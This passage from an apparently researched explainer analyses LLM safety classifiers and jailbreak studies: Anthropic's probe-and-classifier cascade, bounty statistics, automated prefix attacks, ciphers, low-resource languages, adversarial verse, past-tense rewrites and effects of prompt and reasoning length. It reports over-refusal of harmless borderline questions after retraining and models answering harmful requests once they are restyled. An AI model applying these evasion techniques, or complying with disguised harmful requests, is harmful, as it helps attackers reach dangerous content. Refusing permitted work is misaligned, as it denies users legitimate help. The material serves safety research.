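Suppose fifteen tokens in an omelette recipe score −4 and one scores +12. The average is still only −3. A real soufflé recipe should produce high scores for many tokens in a row, which would raise the average. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In use, the system instead keeps an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into the previous average and stores only one number.

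The other change concerns the training loss. An ordinary loss favours an in-between score for the egg-separating step that opens both a soufflé and a meringue recipe, although that step is harmless in both. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how harmful the probe currently scores it:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

BCE is the same cross-entropy penalty as in the earlier classifiers, y is the label, and σ converts a logit to a probability. The temperature τ, which was 1 in these experiments, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

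If a soufflé recipe has smoothed logits of −3, −1 and 4 at three points, the last point gets over 99% of the weight and the loss is about 0.03. A plain average of the three penalties would be 1.46, mostly because the probe scored the opening as harmless. The same three scores on a meringue recipe would give a loss of 3.99, so even one confident false alarm can produce a large loss. The probe also can't reduce its loss by scoring everything as harmless. The weights always add up to 1, so three scores of −3 on a soufflé recipe would give a loss of 3.05.

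Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, by people whose work was not in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and combining them reduced it most. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used. The best probe, which used all the model's layers, let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

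This is a much better result than Alotaibi and Ahmed got from their probe, which stopped none of their attack prompts. One likely reason is that Anthropic's probe was trained on the same kind of exchanges as its classifiers, including disguised ones. It also had access to both the prompt and the answer.

The smoothing can greatly change a probe's error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the entire prompt missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. Applying a moving average to that probe and taking the highest value cut the long-prompt misses to under 2%, but the probe then flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A more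 elaborate probe, which took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 11% of those conversations.

Anthropic's probe may avoid the false alarms because it was trained with the smoothing, whereas Google DeepMind added the moving average after training. But Cunningham and colleagues cut their test conversations to 20,000 tokens, so we can't tell from their 1.4% figure how the probe would do on prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

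### The final score

In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For an escalated exchange, the system combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose an omelette recipe gets a logit of 2 from the probe, which is slightly suspicious, and −4 from the classifier. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the recipe would go through if the threshold were 0.

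It makes sense to keep the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better on the stored attacks than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights using the test data itself, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

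Google DeepMind's experiments give the idea some outside support. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for most cases and passed only the uncertain ones, 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured a lower error than with either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. However, they warn that the error bars are wide and overlap, and that their methods did little against attackers who adapt.

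From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the finished system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, recording the system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The second stage therefore matters a lot to ordinary users, because it would have let about 99 in every 100 escalated exchanges go ahead.

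### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, starting with their own version of the old pair of classifiers. They count a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They then divide the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries participants sent.

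| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The redesign greatly reduced the computing the filters need. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a post for general readers, reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

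In its post, Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Most of that drop came before the redesign, since the old pair in the table already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, although Anthropic measured them in different periods and the traffic may have changed. The post also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure in the paper includes all refusals, including any that were justified.

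The vulnerability rates look like steady progress, but they come from very few discoveries. A Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events, gives a sense of how much such counts can vary by chance. If a system yields μ vulnerabilities on average for a given number of queries, the probability of finding exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!.

Participants found one vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 queries. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the expected number of vulnerabilities, μ, at which the probability of finding one or none is 2.5%. Solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 5.57, or 0.0281 per thousand queries. The same method gives the other limits.

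| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | 95% interval per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Probe and classifier (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

Any rate between 0.0100 and 0.0205 falls within all four intervals. The data don't rule out that the final system is easier to break than the old pair. If the final system's true rate were the same as the two-stage cascade's measured rate, 198,000 queries would turn up one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time.

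Overlapping intervals don't prove that the systems are equally robust, though. The three newer systems, which all read the whole exchange, had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries between them, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If reading the whole exchange made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. That is fairly good evidence for the central idea of the redesign, although pooling the three systems was a choice made after seeing the results. There is much less evidence for ranking the three newer systems against one another.

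Even these intervals are probably too narrow. One skilled person can find several related jailbreaks, so the events aren't fully independent.

The conditions also changed between tests. The old pair guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the robustness. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for jailbreaks that answered only some of the questions. It also gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, which should have made attacks easier. But queries no longer used up participants' credits, so they could make more speculative attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if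 the system were no harder to break.

The number of universal jailbreaks also fell, from four for the old pair to one for the exchange classifier and none for the last two systems. The exchange classifier's one universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming.

But a bounty measures only what its participants manage to do. The table shows five high-risk vulnerabilities for the two-stage system, none of them universal. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote, however, that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

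Automated attacks have since become a more serious problem. In another Anthropic paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically searches for text to place in front of a question. With 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier in 92–100% of attempts, depending on the model, with almost no loss of accuracy. Anthropic had said in its earlier post that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the new system. Zhu and colleagues call Boundary Point Jailbreaking the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards.

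The method leaves the question unchanged, so it isn't obfuscation. A classifier that reads the whole exchange has the context it needs to interpret disguised text, but an attacker can still exploit mistakes in how it scores readable text.

### Ciphers and low-resource languages

Early obfuscation used much simpler disguises, such as the text encodings that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023. Researchers later tried many other ciphers. Most of these disguises now fail against a classifier that reads the whole exchange. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, against such a classifier, and most of the 28 almost never got past it.

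Some complex ciphers got past the classifier in 52–92% of attempts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Those rates may overstate the danger, because Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block, including any in which the model misread the question. Newer models misread fewer questions. Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not, so the vulnerability that Wei and colleagues saw in GPT-4 still grows with ability.

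Translating a request into a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, was at first even easier, because an attacker needed only a translation program. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a success rate against GPT-4 of 79% for attacks in such languages and less than 15% for attacks in widely used ones. Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages, according to *Minionese* (2026).

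Newer tests give conflicting results on how much of this weakness remains. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent forbidden requests to seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. With a single translated message, only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, and its highest rate was 17.4%. Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. The comparison is loose, because Marx and Dunaiski used only the 47 prompts that were translated most accurately by machine. The models they tested were also fairly old. Multi-turn conversations worked much more often, but they worked in English too, so the change of language can't be the main explanation.

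Some models are more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, the reverse of the usual pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations, and found this reversal in 22 of the configurations. Most of the 22 were versions of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with different sampling settings, so the number of separate models is much smaller. Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found that failure to understand the Bengali and other translations explained very little of the difference. OpenAI's GPT models more often followed the usual pattern and were weaker in Swahili or Javanese.

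By contrast, *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, found that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers, though. *TukaBench* (2026) had native speakers grade responses in several African languages. Models had lower jailbreak rates in Igbo and Amharic than in Swahili, but they also gave many more off-target replies, which were neither refusals nor useful answers.

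Translation alone no longer seems to jailbreak many commercial models reliably, though particular combinations of model and language still appear vulnerable. Automated grading adds to the uncertainty. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a joint government test that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated graders disagreed with human experts in several of those languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

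According to the same brief, it remains unclear whether safety gets worse outside English because the main model refuses less, because the classifiers around it miss more, or both. The Forum recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, since the two problems need different fixes.

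## The same request in prose and in verse: how far refusals depend on style

Translating a request can change how well a model understands it as well as how likely the model is to refuse, so changing only the style is, in principle, a cleaner test. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) sent models the same harmful requests in prose and in verse. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse.

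The current version of the paper lists 25 models from nine developers, but Metz and Hsu give the number as 31 in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times report of May 2026 that The Indian Express also carried. The higher figure probably comes from a later study by the same group, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models with five other literary and scholarly styles but no verse.

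### Twenty poems and 1,200 conversions

Bisconti and colleagues used two sets of verse. The first contained 20 poems they wrote themselves, in English and Italian, about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 62% of these. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for all 20 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano for none.

For the second set, Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful requests in English, covering 12 kinds of harm, from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the industry consortium MLCommons. They had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite each request as verse, and discarded the fewer than 1% that no longer fitted their category. They then sent both versions once to every model, with the developer's default safety settings, and got about 60,000 answers.

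Three open models voted on whether each answer was unsafe. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained instructions or technical details that would help someone do harm, or if it merely engaged with the request compliantly. People reviewed the answers on which the models disagreed.

| Developer | Harmful answers, prose | Harmful answers, verse | Verse rate as a multiple of prose rate |
|---|---|---|---|
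| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 8.6 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 9.8 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 5.6 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 7.3 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 3.2 |

A model's results in prose are a poor guide to its results in verse. Qwen's models looked safer than xAI's in prose but did far worse in verse. One of them, Qwen3-Max, went from 2.93% in prose to 55.44% in verse, which is the source of the paper's headline claim of an increase of up to 18 times. The average increase was about fivefold.

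### Why it helps to send the same request twice

Suppose a tester writes 100 soufflé requests and sends each to a model in prose and in verse. These are invented results:

| | Answered in verse | Refused in verse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answered in prose** | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Refused in prose** | 38 | 54 | 92 |
| **Total** | 43 | 57 | 100 |

The model treated 59 of the requests the same way in both forms, so they reveal nothing about style. The other 41 got an answer in one form only. The difference between the two success rates depends entirely on them:

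(38 − 3) / 100 = 35 percentage points.

Some of the 41 would turn up even if the tester sent identical text twice, because a model's answers vary between tries. But if style made no difference, they should split roughly evenly between the two forms, and a split at least as uneven as 38 to 3 would occur about once in a hundred million experiments.

If the tester had instead sent 100 requests in prose and 100 different ones in verse, the verse requests might have been easier to get answered whatever their style. The 20 hand-written poems from Bisconti and colleagues have this problem, because the paper gives no success rate for the same requests in prose. Their 62% success rate therefore can't be compared with the 8.08%, which was measured on different requests. The 1,200 conversions are much better evidence because each has a prose version to compare it with.

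Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, giving harmful answers to 2.27% of the benchmark requests in prose and 0.60% in verse. Because both rates cover the same requests, more of them must have drawn harmful answers only in prose than only in verse.

### Did anything change besides the style?

Comparing each request with its own verse version rules out differences between requests, but the two versions may differ in more than style. Bisconti and colleagues accept that putting a request into verse shifts its meaning slightly. They checked whether the kind of harm had stayed the same, which is a loose test because the verse could ask for something different within the same category and still pass.

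A follow-up by the same group makes this problem look more serious. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied one open model, Qwen3-14B, using the AILuminate requests and verse versions again written by DeepSeek-R1. The verse versions were 3.3 times as long on average and tended to replace openly harmful words with softer or metaphorical ones. Their published instructions told DeepSeek-R1 to disguise the request as well as put it into verse. Bisconti and colleagues say that their own instructions ruled out any optimisation of the harmful content, so the two sets may have differed.

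Sorokoletova and colleagues then varied individual features of the verse on 30 pairs and found that no single feature explained the effect. Adding rhyme to a prose request turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases this was because the rhyming version had lost the words that usually trigger a refusal. They conclude that the jailbreak depends on a build-up of stylistic oddities together with the change in vocabulary.

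The experiment by Bisconti and colleagues shows that a combination of verse, extra length, different words and perhaps deliberate disguise often gets requests past safeguards. Their claim that style alone can do this is therefore too strong. Separating the effects of these changes would take a third version of each request, in plain prose but with the length and vocabulary of the verse.

### Could the judges have produced the gap?

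All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 67.57% of the requests in verse. A model that readily helps with a disguised request may not judge the answer strictly. Five people checked the judges by giving 2,100 labels to 600 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement. Their introduction says the sample was 5% of all the answers, but 600 is about 1% of the 60,000 total.

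Errors by a judge do not necessarily exaggerate a difference. If a judge misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, and does so equally in both forms, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − m − f).

With m = 10% and f = 5%, a true gap of 40 points would shrink to 34. Only errors that differ between the two forms could make the gap too large. For example, a model might respond to a poem by discussing its imagery at length, and a judge might wrongly count the discussion as compliance. But to create the whole effect, the judges would have to flag harmless answers about 35 points more often in verse than in prose.

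Sorokoletova and colleagues also had people check all of their model's answers, which provides some reassurance. The gap was still large, with 46.92% of answers unsafe when the requests were in verse and 10.44% when they were in prose.

### Hand-written against converted verse

The hand-written poems worked better than the conversions on most models, and much better on some that refused most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 45% of the hand-written poems and 9.69% of the conversions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did so for 50% and 8.94%.

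Better writing is one possible explanation, although Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, played down the team's literary skills in an interview quoted in La Nación's *Una investigación demuestra que textos escritos en forma de poema pueden engañar*. He said they had no specialist writers and wrote the poems themselves. The choice of requests is at least as likely an explanation. Success rates for individual poems ran from 24% to 84%, so a different twenty could have given a very different average. The paper also labels them the "top 20", which may mean the researchers picked them from a larger set.

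Sorokoletova and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on their own 20 pairs of requests, which covered the same four subject areas and may have been based on the same poems. They labelled the answers by hand and found seven unsafe answers to the requests in verse and six to those in prose. A test with only 20 pairs and one model could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. Still, six out of 20 is a high rate for plain prose, which suggests that hand-picked requests of this kind may be easier to get answered whatever their style.

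### Large and small models

Bisconti and colleagues argue that smaller models resist verse better than larger ones from the same developer. In their main example, the GPT-5 family, GPT-5 answered two of the 20 poems, GPT-5 mini one and GPT-5 nano none. A difference of one poem is very weak evidence. The rates for prose requests converted to verse support the pattern better, at 6.14%, 3.73% and 1.47% respectively.

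In other model families, smaller models were not consistently safer. GPT-OSS-20B did worse than the larger GPT-OSS-120B (23.26% against 8.94%), and Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-Max. Google's three Gemini 2.5 models were within two percentage points of one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of any model in verse, but when Galisai and colleagues tested it with their other styles, it gave unsafe answers to 25.5% of requests, more than the larger and newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

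Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may sometimes fail to understand the request in a poem, or refuse it because it looks odd, but they say that neither explanation has been verified. A model's developer was a better predictor of its results than its size was, which points to differences in safety training.

### An earlier case, the past tense

Verse changes many features of a request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had already found that a much smaller change had a large effect. They used a language model to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, just as a request for a soufflé recipe might become a question about how people used to make soufflés. Each request got up to 20 rewrites, and the attack counted as a success if any of them drew a harmful answer.

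OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the rewritten ones, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figure for rewritten requests was 65% with a second model as the judge and 73% with a simple rule-based check. Repeated tries account for some of the rise, but the first rewrite alone succeeded 57% of the time.

They also tried the future tense, which is a useful control because it involves just as much rewriting. It was weaker than the past tense on every model. The success rate fell from 88% to 61% on GPT-4o and from 53% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so rewriting alone doesn't fully explain the effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat history as harmless.

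The past tense changes the meaning a little. A question about how cooks made soufflés in 1950 could come from a historian, and a good answer might contain no usable recipe. This happened with o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. GPT-4 judged that they complied with 78% and 84% of the requests, but many of their answers were less specific and less useful to an attacker. The change of tense also affected a classifier that filtered incoming prompts, which blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

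Both studies found a weaker effect on sexual content, which supports the explanation that refusals depend partly on vocabulary. The past tense worked least well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion think telltale words give the request away. Verse raised the success rate least for sexual content (by 25 points) and most for privacy violations (by 45). Safety training that consists mostly of blunt requests would encourage models to rely on familiar words, a case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues proposed.

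### Training on varied phrasings, and its price

The obvious remedy is to add the missing style to the safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests with refusals and mixed them with ordinary conversations in different proportions. Then they tested the retrained models on 50 other harmful requests and 100 harmless questions about similar subjects.

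| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless borderline questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A small amount of training closed the gap, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless questions. Going beyond 5% gave no further protection and caused many more false refusals. The model had apparently become more likely to refuse any question on certain subjects, or perhaps any question that resembled its new training examples.

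The harmless questions were deliberately close to forbidden subjects, so a 22% refusal rate on them does not mean that 22% of everyday users would be turned away. The 2% mix also looks like a reasonable trade-off. It left the model with fewer false refusals than Meta's Llama-3 8B (6% against 19%) and a slightly lower attack success rate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off. Harmless examples in the same style should be especially helpful, because a model that learns to refuse harmful requests in the past tense also needs to learn to answer harmless past-tense questions, such as those about the history of French cooking.

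The test used new requests, but in a style the model had just trained on, so it can't show whether training on the past tense protects against verse, or even against the future tense. If each style needs its own examples, developers will always be behind, because people can keep inventing new styles. Anthropic had trained its classifiers on paraphrases before the 2024 bounty, and participants still got through with paraphrases of another kind.

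Some gaps stay open because closing them would also block legitimate requests. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user presented the attack as an authorised test, according to The Indian Express. Refusing all such requests would turn away companies that want to test their own defences. Anthropic had known about the weakness for weeks and had not fixed it when the report appeared.

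### Newer models, and what the developers say

Galisai and colleagues tested newer models in the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all 31 models, 3.84% of the original AILuminate requests got an unsafe answer, compared with 55.14% of the restyled ones. The rate for restyled requests ranged from 36.83% for the least effective of the five styles to 64.68% for the most effective. Differences between developers remained large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the restyled requests, GPT-5.4 to 30.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73.2%.

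These figures probably overstate the effect of style, and they do not retest verse. Every restyled request also gave the model an analytical task, which brings in the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. The judges were told to mark an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. They were not given the original request, so they could not tell whether a suspicious answer had anything to do with it.

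Anthropic told the New York Times that Claude has several layers of protection and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." One result from Galisai and colleagues is consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to restyled requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's classifiers were first built to cover, but it gave unsafe answers to 26.3% of those about cyber offences. The classifiers may explain the difference, though the study did not test them separately. According to La Gaceta's *La poesía puede hackear la IA*, Helen King, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, also described a systematic, multi-layered approach and said the company was updating its safeguards to recognise harmful intent behind an artistic style.

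The group that ran the verse study also produced both follow-ups. According to MLex, its laboratory is a joint project of Sapienza University in Rome and DEXAI, a company that evaluates AI safety. Some of the researchers therefore have a commercial interest in the subject. The group understandably withholds its most reusable material for safety reasons, but this makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work. The verse study was still a preprint in October 2026, according to the Latvian opinion column *Ar dzejoli var apiet MI drošības noteikumus. Ko tas mums īsti pasaka?* (Taranda, 2026).

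Cisco has independently tested newer models, though it did not isolate the effect of style. Its researchers attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase or build up context after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports single-prompt success rates in the low single digits against GPT-5.4 and the Claude models. In the longer conversations, the rates rose to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for Claude. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova models resisted the conversations better than the single prompts.

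## Experiments on whether length itself weakens refusals

The verse requests that Sorokoletova and colleagues tested were 3.3 times as long as the prose originals, so their length may be part of the reason they worked. Successful jailbreaks can also involve long reasoning and long answers. But the length may only be a side effect, since disguising a request may take extra words, a puzzling request may take more reasoning, and a recipe is longer than a refusal. To test whether length itself weakens refusals, researchers have to change the length and keep everything else the same.

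### Longer prompts

Attackers have used long contexts to lower refusals, but a long context usually differs from a short one in content as well as length. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came close to changing length alone. The researchers studied tasks that are harmless in themselves but involve harmful material, such as translating a hateful text. For the length test, they shortened 94 hateful passages to about 100 tokens each and had six models translate them. Then they repeated each passage until it filled up to half of the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once. People judged the answers because automatic graders had proved unreliable on texts that varied like this.

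On Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the share of harmful answers fell slightly as the text grew. This was because the repetition confused the models, not because they had become safer, and some replies asked the user to stop repeating the text. When the text was close to the longest the models could take, the share rose by up to 7.8 percentage points on Llama 2 and 21.1 on Llama 3. For Llama 3, that is harmful answers on about 20 more of the 94 passages.

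Repetition doesn't perfectly isolate length because it also adds more harmful text, which could make the harm easier to notice and hide an effect of length. The rise on the Llama models might also reflect generally worse performance near the limit of the context window. None of the six models is current.

Chu and colleagues got larger effects without changing the length. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, the rate on four of the models rose by 29 to 49 percentage points as the harmful share of the text fell. On GPT-4 Turbo, replacing five copies of one passage with five different harmful passages cut the rate by 30 points. Content therefore mattered more than length. This is a problem for any study that lengthens a prompt with harmless padding, because padding also lowers the harmful share.

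Filters also missed harmful text when it was mixed with harmless text. Chu and colleagues placed each passage among harmless news articles and put Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, in front of GPT-5.2. When the classifier checked everything at once, 75.5% of the attempts ended in a harmful translation, compared with 3.2% when it checked the same text in chunks of at most 300 words. The improvement must come from how much the classifier read at a time, but a short chunk also has less harmless text to dilute the harmful part. Google DeepMind's averaging probe missed attacks in very long prompts for a similar reason. Chunking probably blocks more harmless text, since every extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

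### Longer reasoning

Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, ran four known jailbreaks on nine models and checked whether the models reasoned longer when their answers were harmful. They did in all three groups of models that the paper plots.

Yang didn't control how long the models reasoned, though, so complying could have caused the longer reasoning rather than the other way round. A model that is going to comply may plan its whole answer before writing it, whereas a refusal needs little planning. Longer reasoning may also have given the judges more text in which to find harm, because an example in their instructions treats the reasoning as part of the answer.

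Yang also compared models with reasoning switched on and off, which is closer to an experiment. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, an attack that adds a computed string to the prompt succeeded 13.0% of the time without reasoning and 26.0% with it. Most other comparisons went the same way, but on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, another attack's success rate fell from 75.6% to 55.2% when reasoning was on.

The widest gaps in the paper are the least informative. A version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained to reason gave harmful answers to 39.0% of requests under the computed-string attack. The paper compares this with 0.2% for a different model without reasoning, Meta's Llama 3, because the DeepSeek version can't switch its reasoning off. For a third attack, the paper lists nearly identical success rates on two different sets of requests for all four Qwen3 models, which looks like a copying error.

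Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HAUNTATTACK*, conclude that length matters less than whether the model recognises what the user wants. They hid forbidden requests inside reasoning problems, then compared average output length with average risk score for models in DeepSeek's R1 family. The stronger models wrote more and got higher risk scores on several versions of this attack, but on some older jailbreaks they got lower scores and sometimes wrote less. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a strong model stops or changes the subject when it recognises the intent, and otherwise works through the problem in depth.

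If they are right, length is mostly a consequence of the failure. But their evidence is also only a correlation, based on averages from a few models, and the length analysis has no separate measure of recognition.

Recognising harmful intent may not be enough to make a model refuse, either. Yang found refusal language in about 80% of harmful responses and concluded that the models usually recognised the request as harmful. That figure is probably too high, because the search phrases include everyday expressions such as "never" and "is not". But Ma and colleagues describe a model that mentioned the danger of a request in its reasoning but still answered it.

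### How difficulty can make length look dangerous

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 soufflé requests, 100 lightly disguised and 100 heavily disguised. However long it reasons, the model gives the recipe for 10% of the lightly disguised requests and 60% of the heavily disguised ones. Heavy disguises take longer to work out, so the model reasons at length about 80 of the heavily disguised requests and 20 of the lightly disguised ones.

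| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Light disguise | 8 recipes from 80 requests (10%) | 2 from 20 (10%) |
| Heavy disguise | 12 from 20 (60%) | 48 from 80 (60%) |
| **All requests** | **20 from 100 (20%)** | **50 from 100 (50%)** |

Over all the requests, recipes are 2.5 times as common after long reasoning. For either disguise taken alone, length makes no difference.

A developer wants to know what would happen if someone set the length instead of letting the model choose it. That probability is

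P(recipe | length set to ℓ) = Σ_d P(recipe | ℓ, d) · P(d),

where d is the type of disguise and P(d) is its share of the requests. Here it comes to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 35% for short and long reasoning alike. If the developer saw only the totals and cut all reasoning short, the model would still give out 70 recipes.

The formula works here because the tester knows which disguises are heavy. Real requests vary in ways nobody can fully measure, so it is better to set the length at random. The tester would send each request to the same model many times with the same prompt, and randomly assign each run to stop early, end naturally or continue for longer. Graders would see only the final answer and wouldn't know which run it came from. Every request would appear at every length, so difficulty couldn't differ between the groups.

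For prompts, the tester would need a short and a long version of each disguise, both containing the same request. Comparing them would show whether length has an effect, and whether that effect appears only when the disguise is heavy.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret the words "some" and "or", points out that a cap on reasoning changes only the number of tokens, while an on/off switch or an effort setting can also change the instructions or template the model receives. Comparisons like Yang's therefore test more than length. But caps cut a thought off in the middle, so the study also takes eight uncapped runs per question and compares the shorter ones with the longer ones. This holds the question constant, but in a safety test a run might still be longer because the model was already working toward a harmful answer.

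### Cutting the reasoning short

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran much of this experiment on four open models. For each prompt they collected eight samples of reasoning, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers from every cut. If q is the share of the eight answers that are refusals, their measure is the average of

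4q(1 − q).

The measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A seven-to-one split gives 0.44, and tossing a coin for each answer would give 0.875 on average. The measured values were below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning and fell further at later cutoffs. Making the models reason beyond their natural stopping point didn't change this.

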